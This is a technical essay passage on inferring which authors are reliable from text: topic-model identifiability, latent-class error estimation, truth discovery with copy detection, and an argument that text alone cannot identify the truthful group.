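Arora and colleagues applied the idea to text. Their condition is that each voice has at least one word that it uses with probability $p$ or more and that no other voice uses. If $v$ is an anchor for voice $k$, the sum for $p_{vd}$ has only one term:

$$p_{vd} = a_{vk}\, w_{kd} .$$

The anchor's frequency in each document is therefore proportional to the weight of its voice. Because the weights in each document must add up to 1, a reader who has one anchor per voice can recover $W$ from these frequencies and then solve for $A$. The reader can also find the anchors from the data. If each word's frequencies across documents are rescaled to add up to 1, the pattern of every non-anchor word is a weighted average of the anchors' patterns, so the anchors are the extreme points.

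This condition restricts the vocabulary. It also requires the weights of different voices to vary separately, since two voices that always appear in the same proportions can't be told apart. Anchors can be rare, and most documents may contain none, but rarer anchors require more documents. The number of documents in Arora and colleagues' guarantee grows as $1/p^6$, so halving an anchor's probability $p$ can multiply it by 64. The documents can be short, but even a reader who knows the voices exactly can't accurately estimate their weights in one short document. A reader can therefore learn what the voices are like without knowing how much of a particular post is in the careful one.

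### The sufficiently scattered condition

Chen and colleagues instead choose the smallest shape that encloses the documents. If each voice has at least one document to itself, those documents are the corners, and the smallest shape gives the right voices. A weaker requirement, called the sufficiently scattered condition, is also enough if the voices are linearly independent.

For three voices, each document is a dot in a triangle, placed according to its weights, and the corners represent documents written entirely in one voice. The condition requires the region spanned by the dots to contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, without touching it in a way that would let an equally small triangle fit around the region at a different angle. Six documents are enough if they mix each pair of voices 70–30 and 30–70, even though none is written entirely in one voice. Mixtures of 60–40 would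 be too close to the middle. Each voice must also be absent from some documents.

*Minimum Volume Topic Modeling* (2019) argues that this assumption is not unreasonable for topics, since many documents cover only a few of them. It may be less reasonable for voices, since a neutral reporting voice, for instance, could appear in almost every news article.

In *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) apply the same condition to words. Each dot is now a word, and its position shows how much each voice uses it. With three voices, every pair must share some words that the third never uses, but no voice needs words that only it uses, so related voices can share much of their vocabulary.

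With only two voices, neither version is weaker than the assumption it was meant to relax. The triangle becomes a line segment, and the dots must include both ends. The condition on documents then requires, for each voice, a document written only in that voice, and the condition on words requires an anchor for each voice.

Huang and colleagues' version in effect chooses the largest shape that fits, while Chen and colleagues' version chooses the smallest. In the example, the largest gives the voices (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), and the smallest gives (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.3, 0.55). The first answer is wrong because the true voices share all their words, and the second is wrong because they never appear alone.

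### Assuming how the weights are distributed

A third way to get a unique answer is to assume a distribution for the weights across documents. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per voice and gives weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ a density proportional to $\prod_k w_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. When the sum of these parameters, $\alpha_0$, is close to zero, almost every document is in a single voice, and when it is large, all documents have nearly the same mixture.

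Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, showed that documents of three words are then enough. Two words from the same document can come from different voices, which blurs the pattern of words that occur together, but under a Dirichlet distribution the reader can calculate the blur and subtract it. Let $q_{uv}$ be the probability that a document's first two words are $u$ and $v$, and let $m_v$ be the overall probability of word $v$. The average weight of voice $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$. Then

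$$(1+\alpha_0)\, q_{uv} - \alpha_0\, m_u m_v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\, a_{uk}\, a_{vk} .$$

The right-hand side has one term per voice, as if each document had only one voice. A similar correction works for three words, and the problem then becomes much like identifying linearly independent types from three observations per author.

This method needs no anchors and no documents in a single voice. The voices may share all their words as long as their distributions are linearly independent. But the reader must know $\alpha_0$, and *Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture of product models* (2025) still lists handling an unknown value as an open question. The Dirichlet distribution also makes any two weights negatively correlated, but a debunking voice and the myth it quotes probably tend to appear together. *Spectral Methods for Correlated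 Topic Models* (Arabshahi, 2016) extends the method to a broader family of distributions that allows positive correlations. Anandkumar and colleagues note that without some assumption about the weights, the reader can recover only the space that the voices span, which in the example is the line and not the two points on it.

### Testing the assumptions

Each of these conditions guarantees a unique answer only among models that satisfy it. A model that violates the condition can produce the same documents, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the condition holds.

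Suppose the true weights in the example are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the narrower voices, the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha_0 = 2$. A reader who assumes that value will recover the wrong voices and find that they fit documents of any length perfectly. Other values of $\alpha_0$ give other voices, which match the probabilities of all three-word documents but not those of longer documents.

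| Assumption | Careful voice uses "evidence" | Alarmist voice uses "evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true voices) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Each voice has an anchor word | 0.70 | 0 |
| Each voice has a document to itself, and the smallest shape is right | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Equal Dirichlet parameters, $\alpha_0 = 1$ | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Equal Dirichlet parameters, $\alpha_0 = 2$ | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Equal Dirichlet parameters, $\alpha_0 = 5$ | 0.63 | 0.07 |

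Data can sometimes refute the assumption that every voice has an anchor word, meaning a word that only that voice uses. Freyaldenhoven and colleagues built a test of this assumption and applied it to 148 transcripts of meetings at which the US Federal Reserve set monetary policy. The test didn't reject the assumption for discussions of economic conditions, but rejected it at the 5% level for discussions of policy strategy. However, no valid test can reliably detect that anchor words are missing if another set of voices that has them would produce the same documents. With exactly two voices such a set always exists, because the reader can extend the line through the two voices' word probabilities in both directions until some word's probability reaches zero. The data therefore can't refute the assumption when a reader divides all writing into one reliable and one unreliable voice.

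The sufficiently scattered condition is also hard to check. Chen and colleagues note that verifying it exactly is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known. They propose a fast randomized check, but users have to run it on estimated weights because the true weights are unobserved.

Another option is to report the range of a quantity over all the factorizations that fit, as Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2022) do. In the example, a document that uses "evidence" with probability 0.35 could have anywhere from 36% to 64% of its text in the careful voice. But with two voices, every factorization that fits ranks the documents in the same order along the scale between alarmist and careful, although it doesn't determine which end is careful. That order may be enough for someone who only wants to sort the documents.

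### What could be an anchor for reliability?

Topics have obvious candidates for anchors, such as "Nasdaq". For reliability, one could look for phrases that only reliable authors use, perhaps "95% confidence interval" or "we have corrected an earlier version of this article". But once a phrase is known to signal reliability, unreliable authors have a reason to copy it.

Suppose the careful voice, $a_1$, uses "confidence interval" with probability 0.01 and an imitator's voice, $a_2$, uses it with probability 0.002. A reader who treats the phrase as an anchor for the careful voice, and who has a genuine anchor for the imitator, will conclude that a document written entirely by the imitator is 20% careful. The reader will also estimate the imitator's voice as $(a_2 - 0.2\,a_1)/0.8$, provided that this leaves no negative probabilities. This subtracts some careful writing from the true voice,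 so the imitator seems a cruder writer than he or she is.

Phrases that only unreliable authors use, such as "what doctors don't want you to know", are less attractive to copy. But unreliable authors have a reason to drop these phrases once readers or spam filters learn to recognize them. A phrase could then remain a perfect anchor but become so rare that identifying the voice it marks would take an enormous corpus. The phrase would also fail to identify authors who are wrong but write in ordinary prose.

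Quotation affects both sorts of phrase. If the voice is whoever is speaking, a quoted phrase can still be an anchor. A debunking that quotes "what doctors don't want you to know" has some weight on the unreliable voice, and a conspiracy site that quotes a health agency has some on the reliable one. But the weights measure whose words a document contains, not what its author endorses. A debunking that spends half its length quoting the myth could have the same weights as an article that spends half its length quoting official advice to mock it. If the voice is instead whoever wrote the document, a reporter who quotes liars also uses their phrases, so those phrases are no longer exclusive to unreliable authors.

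Differences in subject make anchors for reliability even harder to find. Suppose there are four voices: careful and careless writers on finance, and careful and careless writers on health. Both finance voices use "Nasdaq" and both careful voices use "confidence interval", so neither phrase is an anchor. Phrases that mark only the subject or only the level of care can't satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition either, because their patterns of use across the four voices are linearly dependent. The reader can separate the four voices under either condition only with phrases that depend on subject and care together, such as a technical term that only careful health writers use. Such a phrase would identify careful writing about health, but it wouldn't link it to careful writing about finance.

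## Comparing authors who answer the same questions

The methods so far sort authors by how they write. If several sources answer the same questions, a reader can also compare their claims, which may expose authors who are wrong but write in ordinary prose. The hidden variable is then the true answer to each question, and a source's *accuracy* is the probability that it gives that answer. This is latent class analysis with the roles swapped, since the questions now fall into hidden classes and the sources' answers are the observed variables. Sources with similar accuracies form an author type.

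### Error rates without a gold standard

Medical researchers worked on this problem first, because they often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test against a standard test that also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, credit Gart and Buck (1966) and Greenberg and Jekel (1969) with studying the resulting bias. If the standard test wrongly flags some healthy people and the analyst treats them all as ill, the new test seems to miss a case each time it correctly clears one of them. Similarly, if graders check a website against an encyclopedia, the website could lose marks for being right where the encyclopedia is wrong.

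Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that doesn't require known correct answers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that the observers were five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Like other latent class models, Dawid and Skene's model assumes that the observers' errors are independent given the true answer.

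Each source has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the source is to give each answer for each possible true answer. For yes-or-no claims, it contains two error rates, one for affirming false claims and one for denying true ones. The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", estimates these rates starting from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority opinion. It computes each source's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to compute better probabilities for the true answers, and repeats both steps with the new probabilities.

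Walter and Irwig explain why the general model needs at least three sources by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent observed frequencies. With $R$ sources and yes-or-no claims, the model must estimate two error rates for each source and the share of claims that are true, which makes $2R + 1$ unknowns. The possible answer patterns give $2^R - 1$ independent frequencies. Two sources give only three frequencies for five unknowns. The counts first match at three sources, with seven of each.

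Hui and Walter found that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease and each test's error rates are the same in both populations. The results then provide six numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. They analyzed two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. Without knowing who was ill, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture found rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

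For authors, the equivalent would be two sources that both cover the same two subjects, where one subject has a larger share of true claims than the other. Each source would have to be equally error-prone on both subjects, which is doubtful for a health agency that also writes about tax law.

### The three-source formula

A simpler version of the model gives each source a single accuracy $a_i$, the same for true and false claims. An answer is $+1$ if the source affirms the claim and $-1$ if it denies it, and $Y$ is the true answer in the same code. Source $i$'s answer is $X_i = Y S_i$, where $S_i$ is $+1$ if the source is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. The average of $S_i$ is $a_i - (1 - a_i) = 2a_i - 1$.

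Multiplying two sources' answers cancels the truth, because $Y^2 = 1$ whichever answer is correct. If the sources err independently, the average product is

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[X_i X_j] = \mathbb{E}[S_i]\,\mathbb{E}[S_j] = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

This average agreement equals the share of claims on which the two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree. A reader can measure it without knowing a single true answer. For three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the values are:

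| Sources | Calculation | Average agreement | Share of claims on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 | 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 | 56% |

To recover the first source's accuracy from these agreements, multiply the two that involve it and divide by the third:

$$\frac{g_{12}\, g_{13}}{g_{23}} = (2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64 .$$

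The positive square root is 0.8, so $a_1 = 0.9$. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two sources. The calculation fails if one source guesses at random, because the agreements involving that source are then zero.

The square root could also be $-0.8$, which would make the first source's accuracy 0.1. All three agreements are positive, so the three accuracies must be on the same side of 1/2. Either they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, or they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the true answer to every question is the opposite of what the reader thought. Any given pattern of answers is equally likely under both possibilities.

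Hui and Walter's solutions come in such pairs too. In the mirror image of their tuberculosis estimates, 97% of the people in the school district are ill, and both tests are nearly always wrong. They rule it out because they already know that the standard test is of some use. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, likewise prove that their estimates approach either the true answers or the exact reverse. To settle which, they assume that the sources' average accuracy is above 1/2.

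Once the sign is known, the accuracies determine how much weight to give each source. In the example, a majority vote of the three sources would be right 87.6% of the time. If true and false claims are equally common, the best rule weights each source by $\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$, which gives weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The first source outweighs the other two combined, so the reader should always follow it and will be right 90% of the time. With the wrong sign, the reader would always choose the opposite of the first source's answer and be right 10% of the time.

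The Dawid-Skene estimate's advantage over majority voting can be much larger when most sources are guessing. Gao and Zhou constructed such a case, in which voting never converges on the true answers as the crowd grows, while the Dawid-Skene estimate converges on them exponentially fast. But they also found that voting is more robust when the model is wrong.

A similar method works for more than three sources and for sources that are better at recognizing true claims than false ones. A source's *balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) shows that if the sources err independently, the covariances between different sources' answers match the entries of a rank-one matrix, so each covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each source in the pair. The leading eigenvector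 of that matrix ranks the sources by balanced accuracy, but its sign is arbitrary, so the ranking could be reversed.

### More answers and missing data

Many questions have more than two possible answers. With $K$ answers, the confusion matrices can be identified at best up to a renumbering of the true answers, which leaves $K!$ possibilities instead of two. The first general identifiability results for this case used the joint answers of three sources at a time, as Kruskal's theorem does. But three sources share fewer questions than two do, and estimating how often each combination of three answers occurs takes more data than doing so for pairs.

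Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, showed that comparing sources in pairs can be enough. In the simplest case, each possible answer needs a specialist, a source that gives that answer whenever it's correct and never otherwise. A specialist's answer works like an anchor word because it occurs under only one hidden true answer. The result still holds approximately if the specialists make occasional mistakes. Sources don't have to answer every question, as long as each shares enough questions with others.

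Their stronger method requires two separate groups of sources, both with near-specialists for every answer. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, reduced this to a single group, using the sufficiently scattered condition from topic models. They also showed how to fill in the agreement between sources that never answer the same question. For yes-or-no claims with one accuracy per source, the idea reduces to

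$$g_{12} = \frac{g_{13}\, g_{24}}{g_{34}},$$

so two sites that share no questions can still be compared through two others. Careful writers on finance and careful writers on health could be linked in this way, which anchor phrases couldn't do. The chain of shared questions would have to be long enough to connect them, and each source in it would need the same accuracy on both sides of its link.

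### Truth discovery on the web

Database researchers developed similar methods, called *truth discovery*, to combine conflicting information from websites. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) describe the principle these methods share in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*. A source that often provides true information gets a high weight, and information from sources with high weights counts as true. Since the weights and the true information are both unknown, most methods alternate between estimating one and estimating the other.

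Such methods usually make two assumptions. *Source consistency* means that a source is about as accurate on one claim as on another, so its record on other claims is relevant to a disputed one. *Source independence* means that sources make their errors separately.

A typical version comes from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Each question has one true answer and $n$ false ones, and a source that errs picks any of the false answers with equal probability. The score of an answer $v$ is the sum of the weights of the sources that give it:

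$$C(v) = \sum_{i \text{ gives } v} \ln \frac{n a_i}{1 - a_i}, \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{C(v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{C(v')}} .$$

The algorithm starts with the same accuracy for every source, often 0.8, and computes the probability that each answer is correct. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave, and repeats both steps. If there are ten possible false answers, and three sources give one answer while two give another, the majority answer has a probability of 97.5% in the first round.

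These choices also resolve the sign ambiguity. For yes-or-no claims, starting at 0.8 instead of 0.2 amounts to assuming that sources are mostly right. When a question has several possible false answers, assuming that errors are spread evenly among them already breaks the symmetry between truth and error.

Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that list politicians' birthplaces:

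| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

In one illustration, a majority vote wrongly puts Obama's birthplace in Kenya. Truth discovery gets all six birthplaces right, including Obama's in Hawaii, which only Source 2 gives. A method can reach this minority answer by giving Source 1 little weight, since no other source agrees with it on Lincoln, Kennedy or Roosevelt.

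However, agreement alone can't produce this result. Swapping Sources 2 and 3, and also Washington and Obama, leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. If a method treats all sources alike, agreement therefore can't lead it to prefer Hawaii, the minority answer for Obama, without also leading it to prefer Maryland, the minority answer for Washington. Getting both birthplaces right requires something else that favors Source 2, such as a lucky guess about Gandhi's birthplace, on which all three sources differ.

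### How copying breaks the method

Source independence is a common assumption, but Broelemann, Gottron and Kasneci (2018) note in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery* that sources in real data often copy from each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two false reports that spread across the web: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a story that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

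Suppose three sites repeat the same false account. They agree on every claim, so all three average agreements are 1, and the formula gives $(2a_1 - 1)^2 = 1 \times 1 / 1 = 1$. Taking the positive sign gives each site an estimated accuracy of 1, and three sites that were always right would have the same agreements and the same estimates.

Even two copies can badly distort the estimate for an independent source. Suppose two sites publish the same text, which is right 60% of the time, and a third source is right 90% of the time. The copies have an average agreement of 1 with each other and 0.16 with the third source. The formula gives the copies an accuracy of 1. For the third source it gives $(2a_3 - 1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 1$, or an accuracy of 0.58, which is only slightly better than chance and far below the true 0.9.

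A fourth source can reveal that some sources don't err independently. If all errors were independent, $g_{12}\,g_{34}$ would equal $g_{13}\,g_{24}$. With an independent fourth source whose accuracy is 0.8, the first product is $1 \times 0.48$ and the second is $0.16 \times 0.12$, or about 0.02. The reader still can't tell which sources' errors are dependent, because the first two sites might be copies, or they might be infallible while the other two sources share mistakes with each other.

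Walter and Irwig describe a real case with a similar ambiguity. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model estimated that the second reader missed 36% of cases and the other two about 24% and 25%. The second reader may have been less accurate or may have used different criteria. But the same results could also arise if the first and third readers tended to make the same errors, because their agreement would make them look more accurate than they were.

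### Detecting copies from shared errors

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava try to find the copies first. Two independent sources will often agree on a true answer, because there is only one, but they will seldom choose the same false answer out of many. A rare shared error is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true answer, as when two students make identical mistakes on an exam.

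Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate of independent answers, $n$ the number of possible false answers and $c$ the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that two sources are dependent by one of three factors for each question they both answer:

| What the two sources do | Factor | Value for $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 100$, $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | $(1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 1.2 |
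| Give the same false answer | $(cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ | 400 |
| Give different answers | $1-c$ | 0.2 |

With these values, one shared error is about as much evidence of copying as 33 shared truths. The evidence is much weaker if there are few ways to be wrong. For a yes-or-no claim, which has only one false answer, the same formula gives a factor of 4.2 instead of 400. A shared error is also weaker evidence if the false answer is popular for another reason, for instance because it used to be true.

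The algorithm gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers, which can reverse a result. In the earlier example with three sites against two, if the three are exact copies and count as one vote, the two sites' answer becomes about 97% likely.

But the reader can use shared errors only after learning which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues deal with this circularity by alternating between detecting copying and voting on the answers. In their example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copy from Source 3, with some changes, and simple voting gets three of the five researchers wrong.

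The algorithm starts with no information about which shared answers are true. It gives a probability of 0.87 that Sources 1 and 2 are dependent, and 0.99 for each pair among Sources 3, 4 and 5. That difference is enough to discount the copiers' votes and get four employers right. In the next round, the algorithm counts the answers that Sources 1 and 2 share as true, and the probability that these two sources are dependent falls to 0.18. When the algorithm also estimates each source's accuracy, it gets the fifth employer right.

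If the first round had accepted the copied answers, the same reasoning would have worked against Sources 1 and 2. They share two answers that the copiers contradict, and the algorithm would have treated these as rare shared errors. Dong and colleagues warn that unless the algorithm looks for copying from the start, a much-copied source can dominate the first round, and it and its copiers will then seem to share only true answers.

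They tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed the authors of 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 books against their covers:

| Method | Books with the right author list |
|---|---|
| Simple voting | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy, no copy detection | 79% |
| Copy detection, equal accuracies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar lists supporting each other | 89% |

Popular sources were not especially accurate. A simple vote among only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than simple voting.

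They also simulated deliberate falsification. Against 25 other sources, even 1,000 sites that simply copied one falsifier couldn't get a single false answer accepted. But six sites were enough if they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else, though changing many answers this way was much harder because each additional false answer was another shared error the algorithm could find.

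### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers ran the largest test of truth discovery on web text. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used 16 automatic systems to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion webpages. Each fact had a subject, an attribute and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). They estimated the accuracy of the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites that had at least five facts their model classified as correctly extracted.

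Extraction systems make far more mistakes than webpages do. The researchers therefore added a second hidden variable for whether a page states a fact, and estimated it from how the different systems agreed, so that a page would not lose trust because software misread it. They also let a website's accuracy vary by page and by attribute, and combined pages or attributes that had too few facts to judge separately. This relaxed source consistency by allowing a site to be more reliable about birthplaces than about dates.

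The method could run using only agreement and a default starting accuracy of 0.8. But it worked much better when the starting accuracies were based on outside knowledge, mostly from Freebase, a public database of facts. If Freebase listed a different value from the page, the researchers counted the page's value as false. They also rejected impossible claims, such as that an athlete weighed more than 1,000 pounds.

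They used a score that is 1 when a method ranks every true fact above every false one. Using outside knowledge to set the starting values raised the score from 0.439 with the defaults to 0.693. A random ranking would have scored about 0.115, because only 11.5% of the labeled facts were true, so the default version was also informative. The labels for this test came from the same checks that supplied the improved starting values, so the gain may be partly circular.

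The researchers also manually checked 100 websites with estimated accuracies above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their extracted facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site repeatedly stating that its films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

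Knowledge-Based Trust did not check for copying, because existing techniques couldn't handle billions of sources. If many sites had scraped a false birthplace from one page, each copy would have counted as an independent vote, unless Freebase contradicted it.

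## Why the text alone does not say which type is truthful

Comparing sources' answers left two mirror-image possibilities, which truth discovery resolved by assuming that sources are mostly right. The same ambiguity affects every method that uses only the text, so even a better algorithm would need a similar assumption.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose two groups of authors, A and B, disagree on $K$ yes-or-no questions about vaccines. Each group is internally consistent: its members all give the same answers, and those answers don't contradict each other. In world 1, group A is right about every question. In world 2, group B is. The argument has three premises:

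1. Both worlds are possible. Before reading anything, the reader gives world 1 a probability of $q$ and world 2 a probability of $1-q$.
2. The text has the same distribution in both worlds.
3. The reader learns nothing except the text.

Take any rule for choosing a group after reading the text, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that it chooses group A. This probability depends only on the distribution of the text, so it is the same in both worlds. The rule is right if it chooses A in world 1 or B in world 2, which happens with probability

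$$q\alpha + (1-q)(1-\alpha) \leq \max(q,\, 1-q).$$

A reader can reach this limit without using the text, by always choosing the group that seemed more likely at the start. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, since text that is equally probable in both worlds leaves the probability of world 1 at $q$. If $q$ is 1/2, no method does better than a coin toss. The proof holds for any amount of text and computing power.

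Even perfectly separating the authors into groups doesn't show which group is truthful. Suppose someone gives the reader a complete list of each group's members. The same authors give the same answers in both worlds, so the list is the same too, and the proof still applies when the list is added to the text. The reader may know what each group believes, how large it is and how it writes, and still not know which group to trust. This problem remains after the reader has given each group a fixed name, so it goes beyond relabeling.

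The groups don't have to be unanimous. Suppose members of A give their group's usual answer 90% of the time and members of B give theirs 80% of the time. In world 1, A's members are right 90% of the time and B's 20%. In world 2, A's members are right 10% of the time and B's 80%. The text is the same in both worlds, but a reader who already knew that no group is right less than 15% of the time could rule out world 2. That knowledge contradicts the premise that both worlds are possible, and it has to come from outside the text.

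Researchers who study crowds have proved similar results. In *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012), Della Penna and Reid give the example of a professor who has teaching assistants do all the grading. In one case, the assistants all understand the subject and grade honestly. In another, they grade by a shared prejudice, such as favoring neat handwriting, and their grades happen to have the same distribution as the honest ones. A method that uses only the grades must treat the assistants the same way in both cases, so it fails in at least one of them.

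Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, consider how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Suppose everyone agrees to swap "yes" and "no" in their reports. If the distribution of the underlying signals is also swapped, the reports look exactly like honest reports under the original distribution. So for any payment rule designed without knowing how the signals are distributed, swapping pays at least as much as honesty under some distribution.

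### Consistency does not break the tie

If group B contradicted itself, the reader would know that B was wrong somewhere, so one might hope to recognize the truth by its consistency. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applies this idea to a language model's internal activations. Its method searches, without labels, for a direction in the activations that assigns a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. The rationale is that few features of a model other than truth are likely to have this consistency.

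However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and suppose "yes" gets probability $h$ and "no" gets $1-h$. These probabilities add up to 1 and are as confident as possible, so they optimize the method's objective. The rule could be "what is true", but it could equally be "what group A believes" or "what group B believes". The theorem does not determine which of these a search would find in practice. Even when the search finds the right direction, someone still has to decide which end means "true", and Farquhar and colleagues note that the original method used labeled answers for this.

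### When the world causes the text

The natural objection is that the world causes the text. If vaccines were dangerous, doctors would see different patients and write different reports, so the distribution of text would differ from that in a world where vaccines are safe.

What authors write often depends on the facts, but that isn't enough to identify the truthful type from the text. Suppose that in world 1, vaccines are safe, A's members report what they find, and B's members report the opposite. In world 2, vaccines are dangerous, and B's members are the ones who report what they find while A's members report the opposite. Every author's writing depends completely on the facts, but in both worlds A's members write that vaccines are safe and B's members write that they are dangerous.

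To state the general condition, let $P_{w,b}$ be the distribution of the text in world $w$ if authors behave according to $b$, which describes how they form beliefs and what they write. The objection establishes that $P_{1,b} \neq P_{2,b}$, meaning that a change in the world alone would change the text. To rule out one world, the reader needs

$$P_{1,b} \neq P_{2,b'}$$

for every pair of behaviors $b$ and $b'$ that could occur in the respective worlds. The reader must therefore limit which combinations of worlds and authors are possible.

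Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give an example in which nobody lies. They model two surveys, one asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and the other whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Each respondent has a private clue, whose chance of pointing to "yes" depends on the true answer, and votes accordingly. Respondents know these chances and the prior probability of each answer, and they use Bayes' rule to calculate their confidence.

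| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is true | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" is true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two surveys have the same votes and the same confidence levels, but opposite correct answers. A reader who sees only those numbers can't tell the surveys apart, although the facts influence the votes in both. A reader who also knew the first two rows of the table could find both answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) makes the more general point that someone who knew how people would vote in every possible world would only have to find the world that matches the observed votes. Without such knowledge,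 a larger crowd may not help. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a theorem by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) that even the beliefs of infinitely many people don't reveal the true state of the world without very strong assumptions about the information those people received.

For reports of direct observation, readers often do know roughly what people would write in each world. Suppose that after a snowy day in some town, 90% of residents who mention the weather write that it snowed, while after a dry day only 2% do. If 90% of them report snow, it almost certainly snowed. This inference depends on residents being able to recognize snow and usually having no reason to lie about it. Few people who write about vaccine safety have observed it directly. Most pass on what they have read, and some would have written the same article whatever the evidence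 had been, so their articles don't help readers tell which world is real.

Later outcomes can also distinguish the two worlds. If A and B publish different eclipse forecasts and then both report the sky going dark at the same times, B's own reports can count against its forecasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune to illustrate how a hidden fact can become observable. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the position they had calculated. Text written after that night contains evidence for their method that earlier text lacked.

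Even here, the same text could conceivably exist in a world without Neptune, where Galle and every later observer invented their sightings. Readers dismiss this world because so many people could hardly have coordinated such a deception. That judgment about authors makes $q$ very close to 1. The two-worlds argument still holds, but its limit of $\max(q, 1-q)$ is then also close to 1, so it gives no reason to doubt that Neptune exists. The argument matters most where the alternative is believable, as when two schools of historians disagree about what a king said in private and no further witnesses will appear.

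### Restricting the possible worlds

Limiting which worlds are possible can be enough to tell which claims are true, even when the reader sees only disagreements. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who receives an endless stream of pairs in which exactly one item has some property, without being told which. The property could be truth, and each pair could be two claims that can't both be true or both be false. Reversing every label gives the same valid pairs, so if the learner considers both a labeling and its reverse possible, no amount of data can decide between them.

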